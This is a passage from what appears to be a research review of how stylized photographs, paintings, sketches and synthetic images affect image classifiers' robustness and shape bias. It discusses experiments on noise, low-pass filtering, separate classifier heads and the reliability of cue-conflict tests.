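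The loss of texture information is a simpler explanation. Wood grain looks much the same from any angle, so texture may carry over from one collection to another better than outlines do. A network that has learned to disregard texture would lose accuracy on all photographs, familiar or new. The larger loss on Materials fits this explanation. So do the storefront results of Hendrycks and colleagues, where stylized training lowered accuracy about as much on familiar storefronts as on French ones. If viewpoint were the problem, accuracy should have fallen less on the familiar storefronts. Deciding between the two explanations for Lin and colleagues' networks would require the stylized networks' accuracy on undamaged photographs from the original collections, which the results tables leave out.

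Lin and colleagues argue that paintings help because painters put recognizable detail where they want people to look and simplify the rest. A network trained on paintings would then learn to rely on the object and ignore the background. They doubt that paintings show more viewpoints than photographs do, since painters follow conventions.

In a small experiment in *Materials In Paintings (MIP)*, a dataset of 19,325 paintings with labelled materials, four people marked the highlights on drinking glasses in 55 paintings and 55 photographs. The highlights on round and conical glasses followed a regular pattern in the paintings but no clear pattern in the photographs. The annotators also agreed more about the painted highlights, with an average overlap of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for the photographs. Painters therefore seem to make some cues clearer than they are in life. The experiment doesn't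 test whether a network benefits from these clearer cues, and paintings may also help simply because they are additional pictures of the same kinds of things.

### Fine patterns that people can't see

Stylized training gave its largest gains on noisy photographs. To find out why, Lin and colleagues used a low-pass filter to remove the finest detail from the added images. A picture can be described as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that make up large areas of light and dark to fine ones that repeat every few pixels. The filter kept the broad patterns and deleted those that repeat more than 60 times across a picture 224 pixels wide, a cutoff of about one repeat every 3.7 pixels. At a glance, the filtered pictures look identical to the originals.

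They filtered the stylized copies or the paintings, but not the training photographs, and retrained the networks. The table shows accuracy on noisy photographs.

| Training images | Materials | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 43.70% | 62.64% |
| With learned stylization | 61.87% | 85.98% |
| With learned stylization, filtered | 45.82% | 77.55% |
| With paintings | 49.82% | 68.83% |
| With paintings, filtered | 44.95% | 71.16% |

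On Materials, the filter removed 16.1 of the 18.2 points that stylization had added, nearly nine tenths. On PACS it removed 8.4 of 23.3 points, a little over a third. Accuracy under blur, weather and digital effects changed by less than a point in both tasks, so the fine patterns affect accuracy under noise but have little effect under other kinds of damage.

The patterns probably come from the style-transfer software. Lin and colleagues found that SACL's pictures contain stronger fine waves than photographs or paintings, and the kind of decoder used in style transfer can introduce such artefacts. Noise also consists largely of fine, irregular variation. A network trained on pictures full of meaningless fine patterns has presumably learned to give them little weight. To that extent, learned stylization works like adding noise to the training images, and that part of its benefit does not depend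 on the images resembling art.

Lin and colleagues conclude that paintings, unlike stylized photographs, protect against noise mainly through features that people can see. The PACS results support this, since filtering the paintings did not lower the score. On Materials, however, filtering cut the gain from paintings by about four fifths, from 6.1 points to 1.3, which is nearly as large a share as stylization lost.

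The loss on new photographs could also come from the network adapting to the software's artefacts, in which case filtering should restore the accuracy. Filtering raised accuracy on new photographs of materials only from 34.54% to 36.92%, still 4.4 points below the photo-only network, and left the PACS score unchanged at 77.43%, so most of the loss must have another cause.

### Separate classifier heads for photographs and paintings

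Adding paintings to a photograph collection can also reduce accuracy if the network uses the same last layer, or head, to classify both. On Materials, a network with a shared head was more accurate on damaged photographs than one trained on photographs alone, but less accurate on clean ones. Refitting the head on photographs afterwards changed little.

Lin and colleagues trained two heads on the same features, one for photographs and one for paintings, and kept only the photograph head for testing. This raised accuracy on both clean and damaged photographs. It suggests that paintings help a network learn useful features, and that the trouble comes from making one set of class boundaries fit two kinds of picture. The researchers also tried separate heads for stylized photographs, but these did not improve robustness.

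They also tested a penalty that makes the features of photographs and paintings hard to tell apart. On damaged photographs, it lowered accuracy from 57.92% to 55.99% on Materials and from 78.99% to 77.44% on PACS, though both scores were still higher than those from training on photographs alone. A similar penalty had helped Thomas and Kovashka considerably when they trained on photographs and tested on art. The results may differ because a network that will classify photographs can use features that only photographs have, and the penalty discourages it from keeping them.

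### Paintings, sketches and cartoons at a fixed budget

Adding paintings also enlarges the training set, so Lin and colleagues replaced some photographs with artworks and kept the total the same. They assumed that artworks and photographs cost the same to label, and measured accuracy on damaged photographs. On Materials, training on 15,000 photographs and 15,000 paintings gave 56.31% accuracy, compared with 54.73% for 30,000 photographs. The table shows results for several kinds of art on PACS, where artworks replaced half of 1,500 photographs, and on DomainNet, where they replaced a quarter of 120,000.

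| Images that replaced some photographs | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.16% | 36.59% |
| Paintings | 79.41% | 39.00% |
| Cartoons | 75.38% | not tested |
| Sketches | 73.85% | 37.57% |
| Clip art | not tested | 37.00% |
| Quick line drawings | not tested | 35.87% |
| Infographics | not tested | 34.60% |

Paintings were the best replacement in both collections. Half as many labelled images, if some were paintings, could match the best result from photographs alone. On PACS, training on 750 photographs and 750 paintings did almost as well as training on 1,500 of each, which gave 79.65%.

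Sketches and cartoons did not help on PACS, although the drop with cartoons was under a point. The sketches in DomainNet, which have more shading and detail than the line drawings in PACS, helped slightly. Lin and colleagues think paintings balance the two by simplifying a scene while keeping realistic cues that a line drawing leaves out. The ranking also fits a simpler explanation, since the test images are photographs and the kinds of art rank roughly by how much they look like photographs. A lower score here means that a sketch was less useful for training than the photograph it replaced. The order might be quite different for a classifier meant for drawings.

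### Stylizing synthetic photographs

In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues took a million images made by a diffusion model, which don't repeat the training photographs, and used AdaIN to repaint some of them with styles from 1,000 paintings. They reasoned that generated images have good shapes but flawed textures, so replacing the textures should make them more useful. They combined this with TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen simple edit to each picture. The table shows accuracy on clean and damaged test images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

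| Training images | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, damaged | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 77.43% | 48.84% | 61.95% | 24.61% |
| Some stylized | 78.94% | 62.27% | 64.21% | 34.82% |
| Some synthetic | 80.26% | 51.96% | 73.37% | 33.74% |
| Some synthetic, some stylized | 81.25% | 63.69% | 73.09% | 39.23% |
| Simple edits only | 81.85% | 65.87% | 67.99% | 39.40% |
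| All three | 82.40% | 71.56% | 73.07% | 48.00% |

Stylization alone raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on TinyImageNet, whereas it lowered accuracy on ImageNet. The first two datasets are small and contain tiny images, so the extra variety may help more than the loss of texture hurts. Siedel and colleagues also left many images unaltered and could give a photograph a new style on later passes. Once the training set included synthetic images, stylizing some of them lowered clean accuracy slightly on TinyImageNet.

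The simple edits did better than stylization on every measure in the table. Adding stylization to the edits and the synthetic images still raised accuracy on damaged images, from 67.10% to 71.56% on CIFAR-100 and from 45.57% to 48.00% on TinyImageNet.

The synthetic images raised clean accuracy on TinyImageNet from 62% to 73%, but this gain calls for some caution. The generator had trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, so its images added information that the small training set lacked. Bansal and Grover's results on generated renditions also depended on their generator's training data.

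The best scores on damaged images came after training for 600 passes. The same networks reached 97.01% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 83.12% on CIFAR-100 and 74.69% on TinyImageNet. For damaged TinyImageNet images, the results table gives 50.15%, slightly less than the 50.86% in the abstract. Siedel and colleagues say that their combination practically eliminates overfitting. We would expect this from Lin and colleagues' repetition account, since a synthetic image shows a new object in a new pose. But Siedel and colleagues did not test on artworks or newly collected photographs, so it is unknown whether stylized synthetic images avoid the loss that stylized copies caused.

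*Stylized Structural Patterns for Improved Neural Network Pre-training* (2025) also attributes the weakness of synthetic images to unrealistic textures and colours, but proposes the opposite remedy. It transfers the look of real photographs onto synthetic images before a network trains on them.

### Later comparisons of real and synthetic images

In *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to edit training images according to a written instruction, such as "a sketch of an elephant". They trained on one domain at a time and tested on the others, using PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet and a collection of photographs in different surroundings. Averaged over all four, a ResNet-50 trained with the edited images scored 5 points higher than with PixMix, the best of the older augmentations they tried. However, the instructions named the kind of picture in the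 test, so the method relied on knowing the test domain in advance. They also found that real images retrieved from the generator's training data gave competitive results in several cases.

*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found a clearer advantage for real images when fine-tuning CLIP to recognize types of aircraft. Adding synthetic images to 139,000 retrieved real ones significantly lowered accuracy, although the mixture still beat synthetic images alone. Recognizing aircraft in photographs is very different from recognizing objects in art, but real artworks can also be retrieved, because the web has many labelled drawings and paintings.

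Synthetic images did better in *SynGallery* (2026), where the task is to identify a particular painting, not the objects in it. The training images show catalogue photographs of paintings inside computer-generated galleries, from several viewpoints. Training on 12,403 of these images gave a precision score of 73.47 out of 100, against 67.18 for the same number of original studio photographs. The synthetic images add new viewpoints, which stylized copies don't. Because a painting is flat, software can show it convincingly from another angle, which is much harder to do with a dog in a photograph.

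*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* tested real renditions on a far larger scale, training each CLIP model on 57 million web images. Renditions here are pictures with flat or simplified textures, so a very realistic painting might not count. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised average accuracy on renditions from 21.98% to 40.48% and barely changed accuracy on photographs (37.28% against 36.88%). On test sets with wrongly sorted pictures removed, the gain on renditions was larger, from 17.81% to 40.78%, and accuracy on photographs fell by 0.75 points.

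Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, which is encouraging for anyone with many photographs and little labelled art. The best proportion is less clear. The text gives a recommended range from one rendition for every three photographs to equal numbers, while a figure caption gives the reverse, from equal numbers to three renditions per photograph. Equal numbers fall within both ranges, and Lin and colleagues also had success with equal numbers of photographs and paintings on PACS.

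## Whether stylized training works by teaching shape

Stylized training usually improves recognition of renditions, and the best-known explanation is that it teaches a network to rely on shape, a tendency called shape bias. This explanation assumes that networks trained on photographs recognize objects largely by texture, that style transfer scrambles texture but keeps shape, that training on stylized images makes a network rely on shape, and that this reliance carries over to artworks. The rival explanation is that stylized images help by adding variety, and that the higher shape bias is only a side effect. To choose between the two, researchers have to raise shape bias without style transfer, or compare many networks that differ in both shape bias and accuracy.

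### Where texture bias comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether convolutional networks can learn shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the shape or the texture in images that contain both. The fairest of their three image sets used Navon figures, in which many small copies of one letter form a different, large letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and training to learn the large letter. The texture bias of ImageNet networks therefore seems to come mainly from their training data and methods rather than their design.

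Cropping is part of the reason networks rely on texture. Training programs usually show a network a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, enlarged to full size. A small piece of a dog photograph may contain plenty of fur and no outline. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the photograph instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tried. In ResNet-50 it rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but top-1 accuracy on photographs fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

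Simple changes to the appearance of images also raised shape bias. With ordinary random crops, adding noise to half the training images gave a shape bias of 30.7%, distorting their colours gave 25.8%, and blurring them gave 25.2%. Rotating images by quarter turns or cutting out a patch made little difference. The type of network mattered less. A ResNet-50 with attention in place of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version.

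Texture-biased networks also hold a good deal of shape information. Hermann and colleagues froze photo-trained networks and fitted a new classifier to their features. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifier correctly identified the shape in 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Shape was harder to recover from later layers, so the networks seem to discard some of it in their final layers.

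Evidence of texture bias also comes from real photographs. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) showed networks pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as stripes and grids, and recorded which objects the networks named to measure how strongly they associate each texture with each object. They then matched every test photograph to the texture that drew the most similar response. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the dominant texture of their class and photographs with other textures. Over 90% of the natural adversarial examples they tested, which are unaltered photographs that networks confidently misname, had a texture other than the dominant one for their true class.

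These results come partly from the method itself, which assigns textures based on the network's own answers. If a network mistakes a photograph of a lizard for a honeycomb, the method will probably assign the photograph a honeycomb-like texture, which counts as a mismatch with "lizard". Ten graduate students, choosing among four textures for each photograph, agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The assigned textures are therefore often visible in the pictures, but this check used ordinary ImageNet photographs, not the natural adversarial examples.

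So the first claim holds for networks trained in the usual way. It describes which cue they rely on most, although they can represent shape much better than their answers suggest.

### What the cue-conflict score measures

Most of the evidence about shape bias comes from the cue-conflict images, which Geirhos and colleagues made by style transfer. Any flaw in how style transfer separates shape from texture therefore affects both the training images and the test images.

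*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports a study in which 88 people named the shape or the texture in randomly chosen images. The measure of agreement was Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P$ is the share of pairs of people who give the same answer and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On the cue-conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If there were 16 equally common answers, two people would agree on the shape about three quarters of the time and on the texture about one third of the time.

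People's shape bias of 96% may therefore come partly from a preference for shape and partly from difficulty naming the textures. People also gave many shape answers when Geirhos and colleagues told them to click on the texture, but some of them may not have recognized it.

The list of permitted answers also affects the score. If a network ranks rabbit first, cat second and dog third for an image, it is scored as recognizing a cat when the test allows only cat and dog. *On the Reliability* reports that convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21% when they could give any ImageNet class. With the restricted list, the averages rose to 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, shape's share of the answers that matched either shape or texture would be about 16% with the full list and 40% with the short one.

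The score is also a ratio, so it rises when a network gets better at shape and when it gets worse at texture.

The images also weaken the second claim. Networks' accuracy on the "shape" of cue-conflict images correlated with their accuracy on edge drawings but not with their accuracy on silhouettes, so style transfer preserves edges better than it isolates an object's whole form. Their accuracy on the "texture" also correlated somewhat with their accuracy on pure shape images, so style transfer leaves some shape information in the texture.

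Cue-conflict images do look more natural than silhouettes or edge drawings. *On the Reliability* proposes a replacement that tests shape on ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and texture on ten others with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. Agreement between people is much higher (0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture), and each cue gets its own score. But the test doesn't make a network choose between the shape of one animal and the skin of another, which was the original question.

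The score can also be read more cautiously. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) uses it but follows Burgert and colleagues in separating a network's preference for a cue from its reliance on that cue. A network may choose texture when shape and texture conflict and still recognize the object when its texture is gone. Burgert and colleagues tested reliance by degrading cues and measuring how the network's predictions changed. *On the Reliability* argues that these tests don't fully account for fine texture. Kihara and colleagues treat cue-conflict and cue-degradation tests as complementary, which seems sensible, since a drawing usually removes photographic texture and rarely replaces it with the skin of another animal.

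### Raising shape bias with edge maps

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, raised shape bias without style transfer. They used a neural edge detector to turn photographs into black-and-white edge maps, which keep contours and remove nearly all texture. They trained a ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes, first on edge maps alone and then on edge maps and photographs together. Other versions used stylized photographs, stylized edge maps, or an equal blend of a stylized edge map and its original photograph. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs.

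The table shows the models' answers on 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy across the 15 types of corruption in ImageNet-C. Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers.

| First-stage training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.69% |
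| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.64% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.01% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, with stylized photographs in the second stage | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.55% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 78.96% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly less accurate on damaged photographs than the one trained on photographs. Training on the blended images gave the highest accuracy on damaged photographs but only half as many shape answers as training on edge maps. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the variety of styles, and that shape bias is a by-product.

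Mummadi and colleagues judged shape bias by the number of shape answers and by how far accuracy fell when they shuffled pieces of a photograph. By the usual ratio, the network trained on stylized photographs is the most shape-biased of the six, because it almost never chose the texture. Shape bias matches robustness better by that ratio, but two networks still don't fit. The one trained on edge maps had a shape bias of 75% and no gain in robustness, while the one trained on blended images was the most robust with a shape bias of only 63%. So the conclusion that shape bias doesn't explain robustness holds under either measure, though 100 images and 20 classes are a small basis for it.

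Mummadi and colleagues' result on noise and blur doesn't necessarily extend to artworks. Noise and blur damage edges, so a network that depends on edges should have trouble with images corrupted this way. The same network might do well on a pen drawing, which consists of clean edges, but the study did not test this.

Mummadi and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on the third claim, that stylized images make a network rely on shape. They took a network trained on photographs and froze everything except the numbers in its normalization layers, which multiply each channel by one learned number and add another. They then retrained only these numbers on stylized photographs. Accuracy on stylized photographs rose from 42.0% to 68.0%, and the number of shape answers on a larger set of 400 cue-conflict images rose from 63 to 130. Since the filters had not changed, the network must already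 have had features for shape and given them little weight. That agrees with what Hermann and colleagues recovered from frozen networks. Stylized training does shift a network towards shape, but at least part of the shift comes from reweighting features it learned from photographs.

### Shape bias and accuracy on renditions and sketches

Hermann and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that models with a stronger shape bias recognize drawings better. They added simple changes to ResNet-50's training one after another, so each row below includes the changes in the rows above it. Accuracy is top-1, and the sketches come from ImageNet-Sketch, which has 1,000 classes.

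| Training | Shape bias | Photographs | Sketches | Stylized photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
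| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

Shape bias more than tripled and accuracy on sketches rose by 8 points, but the two did not rise together. Colour distortion alone accounted for 5.7 points of the gain on sketches but raised shape bias by only 6.3 points. The last three changes raised shape bias by another 26 points and accuracy on sketches by less than one, while accuracy on photographs fell by almost 5. Most of the gain on sketches could therefore have a simpler explanation than shape. Sketches have little or no colour, so a network that has learned not to depend on colour loses less accuracy on them.

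Colour distortion also compares well with style transfer. Gavrikov and Keuper tested 48 differently trained versions of ResNet-50. On sketches, the ordinary network scored 24.09% and the one trained on both SIN and photographs scored 29.70%. This 5.6-point gain is almost the same as the gain from colour distortion in the experiment by Hermann and colleagues, where accuracy on photographs did not fall.

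Gavrikov and Keuper also measured the shape bias of their networks, and the table shows a selection that covers most of the range. The two adversarial rows differ in how much training could alter each photograph.

| Training | Shape bias | Photographs | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 21% | 76.15% | 36.16% | 24.09% |
| SIN only | 81% | 60.18% | 40.17% | 30.09% |
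| AugMix | 30% | 77.53% | 41.03% | 28.49% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.80% | 46.79% | 32.62% |
| Adversarial, small changes | 45% | 72.04% | 40.96% | 24.51% |
| Adversarial, large changes | 72% | 54.53% | 34.84% | 18.57% |

AugMix, with a shape bias of 30%, did slightly better on real renditions than SIN-only training, which had a shape bias of 81%. Adversarial training with large changes to the images produced a high shape bias but did worse than ordinary training on renditions, sketches and photographs. A network can therefore improve on renditions with little shape bias, and a strong shape bias doesn't guarantee improvement.

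Across all 48 networks, the most consistent pattern was that those with a higher shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Hermann and colleagues had found the opposite among 16 leading network designs. The two results are compatible because the first compares ways of training one design and the second compares designs trained in the same way. A correlation across designs is a poor predictor of what a change in training will do.

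Among networks without adversarial training, Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate positive correlation between shape bias and accuracy on a group of tests they call "concepts". For adversarially trained networks, accuracy was highest at a shape bias of about 50% and fell on either side. They think shape bias plausibly helps on these tests because renditions lack the textures of photographs. However, the group averages ImageNet-R and the sketches with stylized photographs. Accuracy on stylized photographs varied far more between networks than accuracy on the other two, so it influences the ranking most. Part of the correlation therefore comes from synthetic images.

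A narrower comparison within the same set supports the fourth claim better. One earlier project trained three of the networks, steering one towards shape, one towards texture and one towards both. On ImageNet-R, the shape version scored 40.64%, the texture version 36.76% and the combined version 40.77%, against 36.16% for ordinary training. The order was the same on sketches. All three were trained on altered images, yet the texture version gained almost nothing, so added variety alone probably doesn't explain the other two versions' gains. But pushing the network away from texture was unnecessary, because the combined version did just as well as the shape version and was the most accurate on photographs.

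Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations, such as blur, rotation and brightness changes, and tested it on 17 sets of altered images. Five of these form a "style" group of sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, stylized photographs and cue-conflict images. The other twelve form a "noise" group of images with noise, blur and similar damage. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on the style group and fell on the noise group. They conclude that a higher shape bias does not in itself make a network more robust.

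The rise on the style group is the more relevant result for recognizing artworks, but the design exaggerates it. The cue-conflict images belong to the style group and also supply the shape-bias score, so a network that gives more shape answers scores higher on both. Some of the improvement also had nothing to do with texture. Shifting the training pictures sideways, which keeps all their texture, raised average accuracy on the style group from 28.92% to 33.19%.

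Golpayegani and colleagues also argue that an augmentation can improve accuracy on both clean and altered photographs. Their evidence for this is weaker. Each augmented training set was twice the size of the ordinary one, so the augmented networks trained for about twice as long. All the clean accuracies they list are also multiples of 1/256, and their batch size was 256, so the figures may come from a single batch of test images. In that case, the baseline's 89.06% and the best network's 94.92% differ by 15 pictures.

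The evidence therefore supports only a weak form of the fourth claim. Some attention to shape probably helps networks recognize renditions, but the benefit seems to level off or reverse well before a network reaches the 81% shape bias that SIN-only training produces.

### Local contours and overall form

A network can "rely on shape" in several ways. It might simply use texture less, like the SIN-trained network of Mummadi and colleagues, which classified 2 out of 100 images by their texture. It might make more use of local contours, such as the curve of an ear or the rim of a cup. Or it might use an object's overall form, such as how an elephant's ears, trunk and legs fit together. Any of these changes can raise the cue-conflict score.

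An experiment by Kihara and colleagues shows how much local contours can increase a network's shape bias. They used a network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs as a teacher. An event camera records only changes in brightness, so it picks up edges far more reliably than flat areas. They then trained a ResNet-34 on the ordinary photographs to match both the correct labels and the teacher's predictions. Its shape bias moved most of the way towards that of people. Its accuracy on clean photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7%, but the network lost only 5.1 points when the photographs were turned grey, compared with 11.5 for the ordinary network.

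Kihara and colleagues attribute the network's shape bias to edge-based features. The network held up better than the ordinary one under heavy JPEG compression, which removes fine texture, but worse under heavy pixelation, which breaks contours into steps. A shape bias close to a person's can therefore come from edges, and it doesn't show that the network sees the whole object as a person does.

Stylized training seems to have a similar effect, which would explain why Kalischek and colleagues' SIN-trained network improved on edge drawings but not on silhouettes. Stylized training also barely raised the score on Doshi and colleagues' anagram test, in which the same pieces form two different objects. Adversarial training likewise raised shape bias without a matching gain on this test. The test images were generated from prompts for paintings in simple black paint on a grey background, so stylized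 training did little to improve recognition of overall form even in pictures without photographic colour and texture.

Across the 86 networks that Doshi and colleagues tested, shape bias and the anagram score had a correlation of 0.64, so shape bias accounted for only about 41% of the variation. Accuracy on photographs predicted the anagram score no better. Two transformers of the same size scored 76.35% and 74.96% on ImageNet, but the first, trained on labelled photographs, recognized both objects in 23.61% of the pairs, while the second, SigLIP, trained on images paired with text, did so in 77.78%.

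To find out how a strong network recognizes overall form, Doshi and colleagues also limited which image patches could exchange information in the middle layers of DINOv2, a transformer that learns from unlabelled images. The anagram score collapsed when each patch could use only its near neighbours, but hardly changed when each could use only distant patches. Recognizing overall form therefore depends on links between distant parts of the picture, and stylized training doesn't require a network to use those links as long as local contours are enough to name the object.

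To recognize a horse in a realistic oil painting, a network mostly has to cope with unfamiliar texture and colour. In a careful line drawing, it has to use contours, which are close to those in a photograph. Stylized training can help with both. A Modigliani portrait keeps the order of the features but not their contours, so the network has to use the arrangement of parts and recognize the face despite distances between them that no photograph shows.

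This helps explain why the StyleCOCO detector missed highly abstract figures. It also makes the anagram test only a partial guide to such works, because the test measures whether a network notices how parts are arranged, not how much stretching it tolerates. Yaniv and colleagues trained for that tolerance by warping faces, but the warping helped only when combined with stylization. Cubist pictures also rearrange the parts, so an intact eye or hand may be a better clue in them than the whole figure. None of these studies tested the effect of distortion directly by grouping real artworks by how much the artist changed the proportions and comparing networks on each group.
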